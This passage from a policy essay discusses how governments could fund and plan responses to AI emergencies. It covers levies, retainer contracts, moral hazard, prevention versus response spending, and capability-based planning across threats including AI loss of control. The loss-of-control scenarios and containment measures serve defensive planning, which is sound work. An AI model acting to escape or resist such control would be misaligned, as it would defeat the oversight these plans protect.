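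Designing a levy is harder than making it affordable. Charging companies more for each incident they report would discourage reporting, so it would be better to base the fee on spending or computing power. Foreign developers of open-weight models would mostly avoid paying it. An agency that depends on fees from a few large companies may also be reluctant to offend them.

Advance contracts suit capacity that private firms already have, such as forensic investigators or spare computing power. The government pays a retainer and can call on the firm at once. BARDA's factory and ventilator contracts failed partly because firms had too little regular work or could leave the contract cheaply. An AI contract would therefore need unannounced call-outs and a penalty larger than what the firm could earn from another customer that week. A widespread emergency would create many such customers.

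A levy looks like the best way to fund a permanent core staff, because its revenue grows with the industry and does not depend on a yearly vote. Short-term contracts could then add people. Congress would still have to create the levy, and could abolish it.

Standing response capacity may not stay idle for long. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), describes damaging AI incidents as a possible lasting feature of an economy full of AI agents. If that is right, a response team could stay in practice by responding to smaller incidents, as the Epidemic Intelligence Service does. The roughly 30 cases that leading AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 would have kept a small team busy.

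### Whether readiness encourages risk

A bank that expects a rescue may take bigger risks. Similarly, an AI company that trusts responders to contain any accident might release a model sooner. This worry is reasonable because Egan and colleagues present good incident response partly as a way to keep one setback from causing a panic that delays American AI by years.

The comparison with a bank rescue depends on who gains from the response. A rescue gives a bank money, whereas the response to an AI emergency may take a developer's product offline and give its records to investigators. The developer still gains something, since a smaller disaster brings less blame and fewer lawsuits. Charging the developer for the response would offset part of that gain.

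The effect on governments is harder to remove. Ministers with a response plan may feel less need to regulate, even if nobody has tested it. Publishing the results of drills, including the failures, would make false confidence harder to sustain.

### Prevention or response

Critics may accept that readiness is useful but argue that the same money would do more good if spent on preventing emergencies. The expected harm in a year is the chance of an emergency multiplied by the damage it would do. Cutting either by 1% therefore reduces expected harm by the same amount, so money should go to whichever cut is cheaper.

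Suppose an AI emergency has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and would cause $10 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A $5 million programme of drills, contacts and log-keeping pays for itself if it reduces the damage by 0.5%. To break even, the same money spent on prevention would have to lower the chance from 10% to 9.95%. Nobody has measured either effect for AI. But people usually take the cheapest steps first, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that the literature on loss of control deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention. If spending has followed the same pattern, the first few million dollars for response would probably be well spent.

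That argument fails where a response cannot reduce the damage. Gruetzemacher distinguishes between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. When it is impossible, only earlier work can help, by preventing the loss of control or making society better able to withstand it. Wasil and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about stolen model weights. They would put most of the effort for that scenario into preventing the theft, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

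Some work helps with both prevention and response, so there is little need to choose between them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies an engineering method for tracing how the controls on a system could fail. A company would use the results mainly to improve its safeguards, but if it shared them, governments could also use them to write response plans and exercises. Monitoring and access controls also help to prevent incidents and to contain them.

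### Preparing for an unknown emergency

The next AI emergency may be unlike anything planners have imagined, just as COVID-19 did not fit Britain's influenza plan. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments look for abilities that would help in many different emergencies instead of trying to pick the most likely one.

Their method starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, which gives eight combinations to fill with scenarios. They then consider actions a government might take, such as mobilising its institutions or containing a model's deployment. For each action and scenario, they ask whether the action applies, whether a competent government could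 improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

Coordination seems useful in many emergencies but rarely enough to end one. In a trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share.

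The trial is weak evidence for any particular ranking. The team's own members rated 13 of its 65 actions, with at most two ratings per action, and a different team might have chosen different scenarios. But the method is still an answer to the objection in principle, because a government can find out who has the authority to shut down a data centre without knowing why it might need to.

The results also suggest that general preparation has limits. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated actions at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of 12 actions had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be 28%. In these scenarios, a government that has most of what it needs may still fail, and a drill that tests each part separately would not reveal this risk.

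Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments start with two cheap steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which people in companies, agencies and allied countries would answer a call. Governments could also adapt some international arrangements without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis procedures, which coordinate financial authorities across countries, to financial shocks caused by AI.

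Lists of scenarios also become outdated. US planners drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list continued to shape the government's preparations long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments agree in advance on signposts that would require a revision. One signpost could be the release of the first open-weight model that matches a restricted model's hacking skills.
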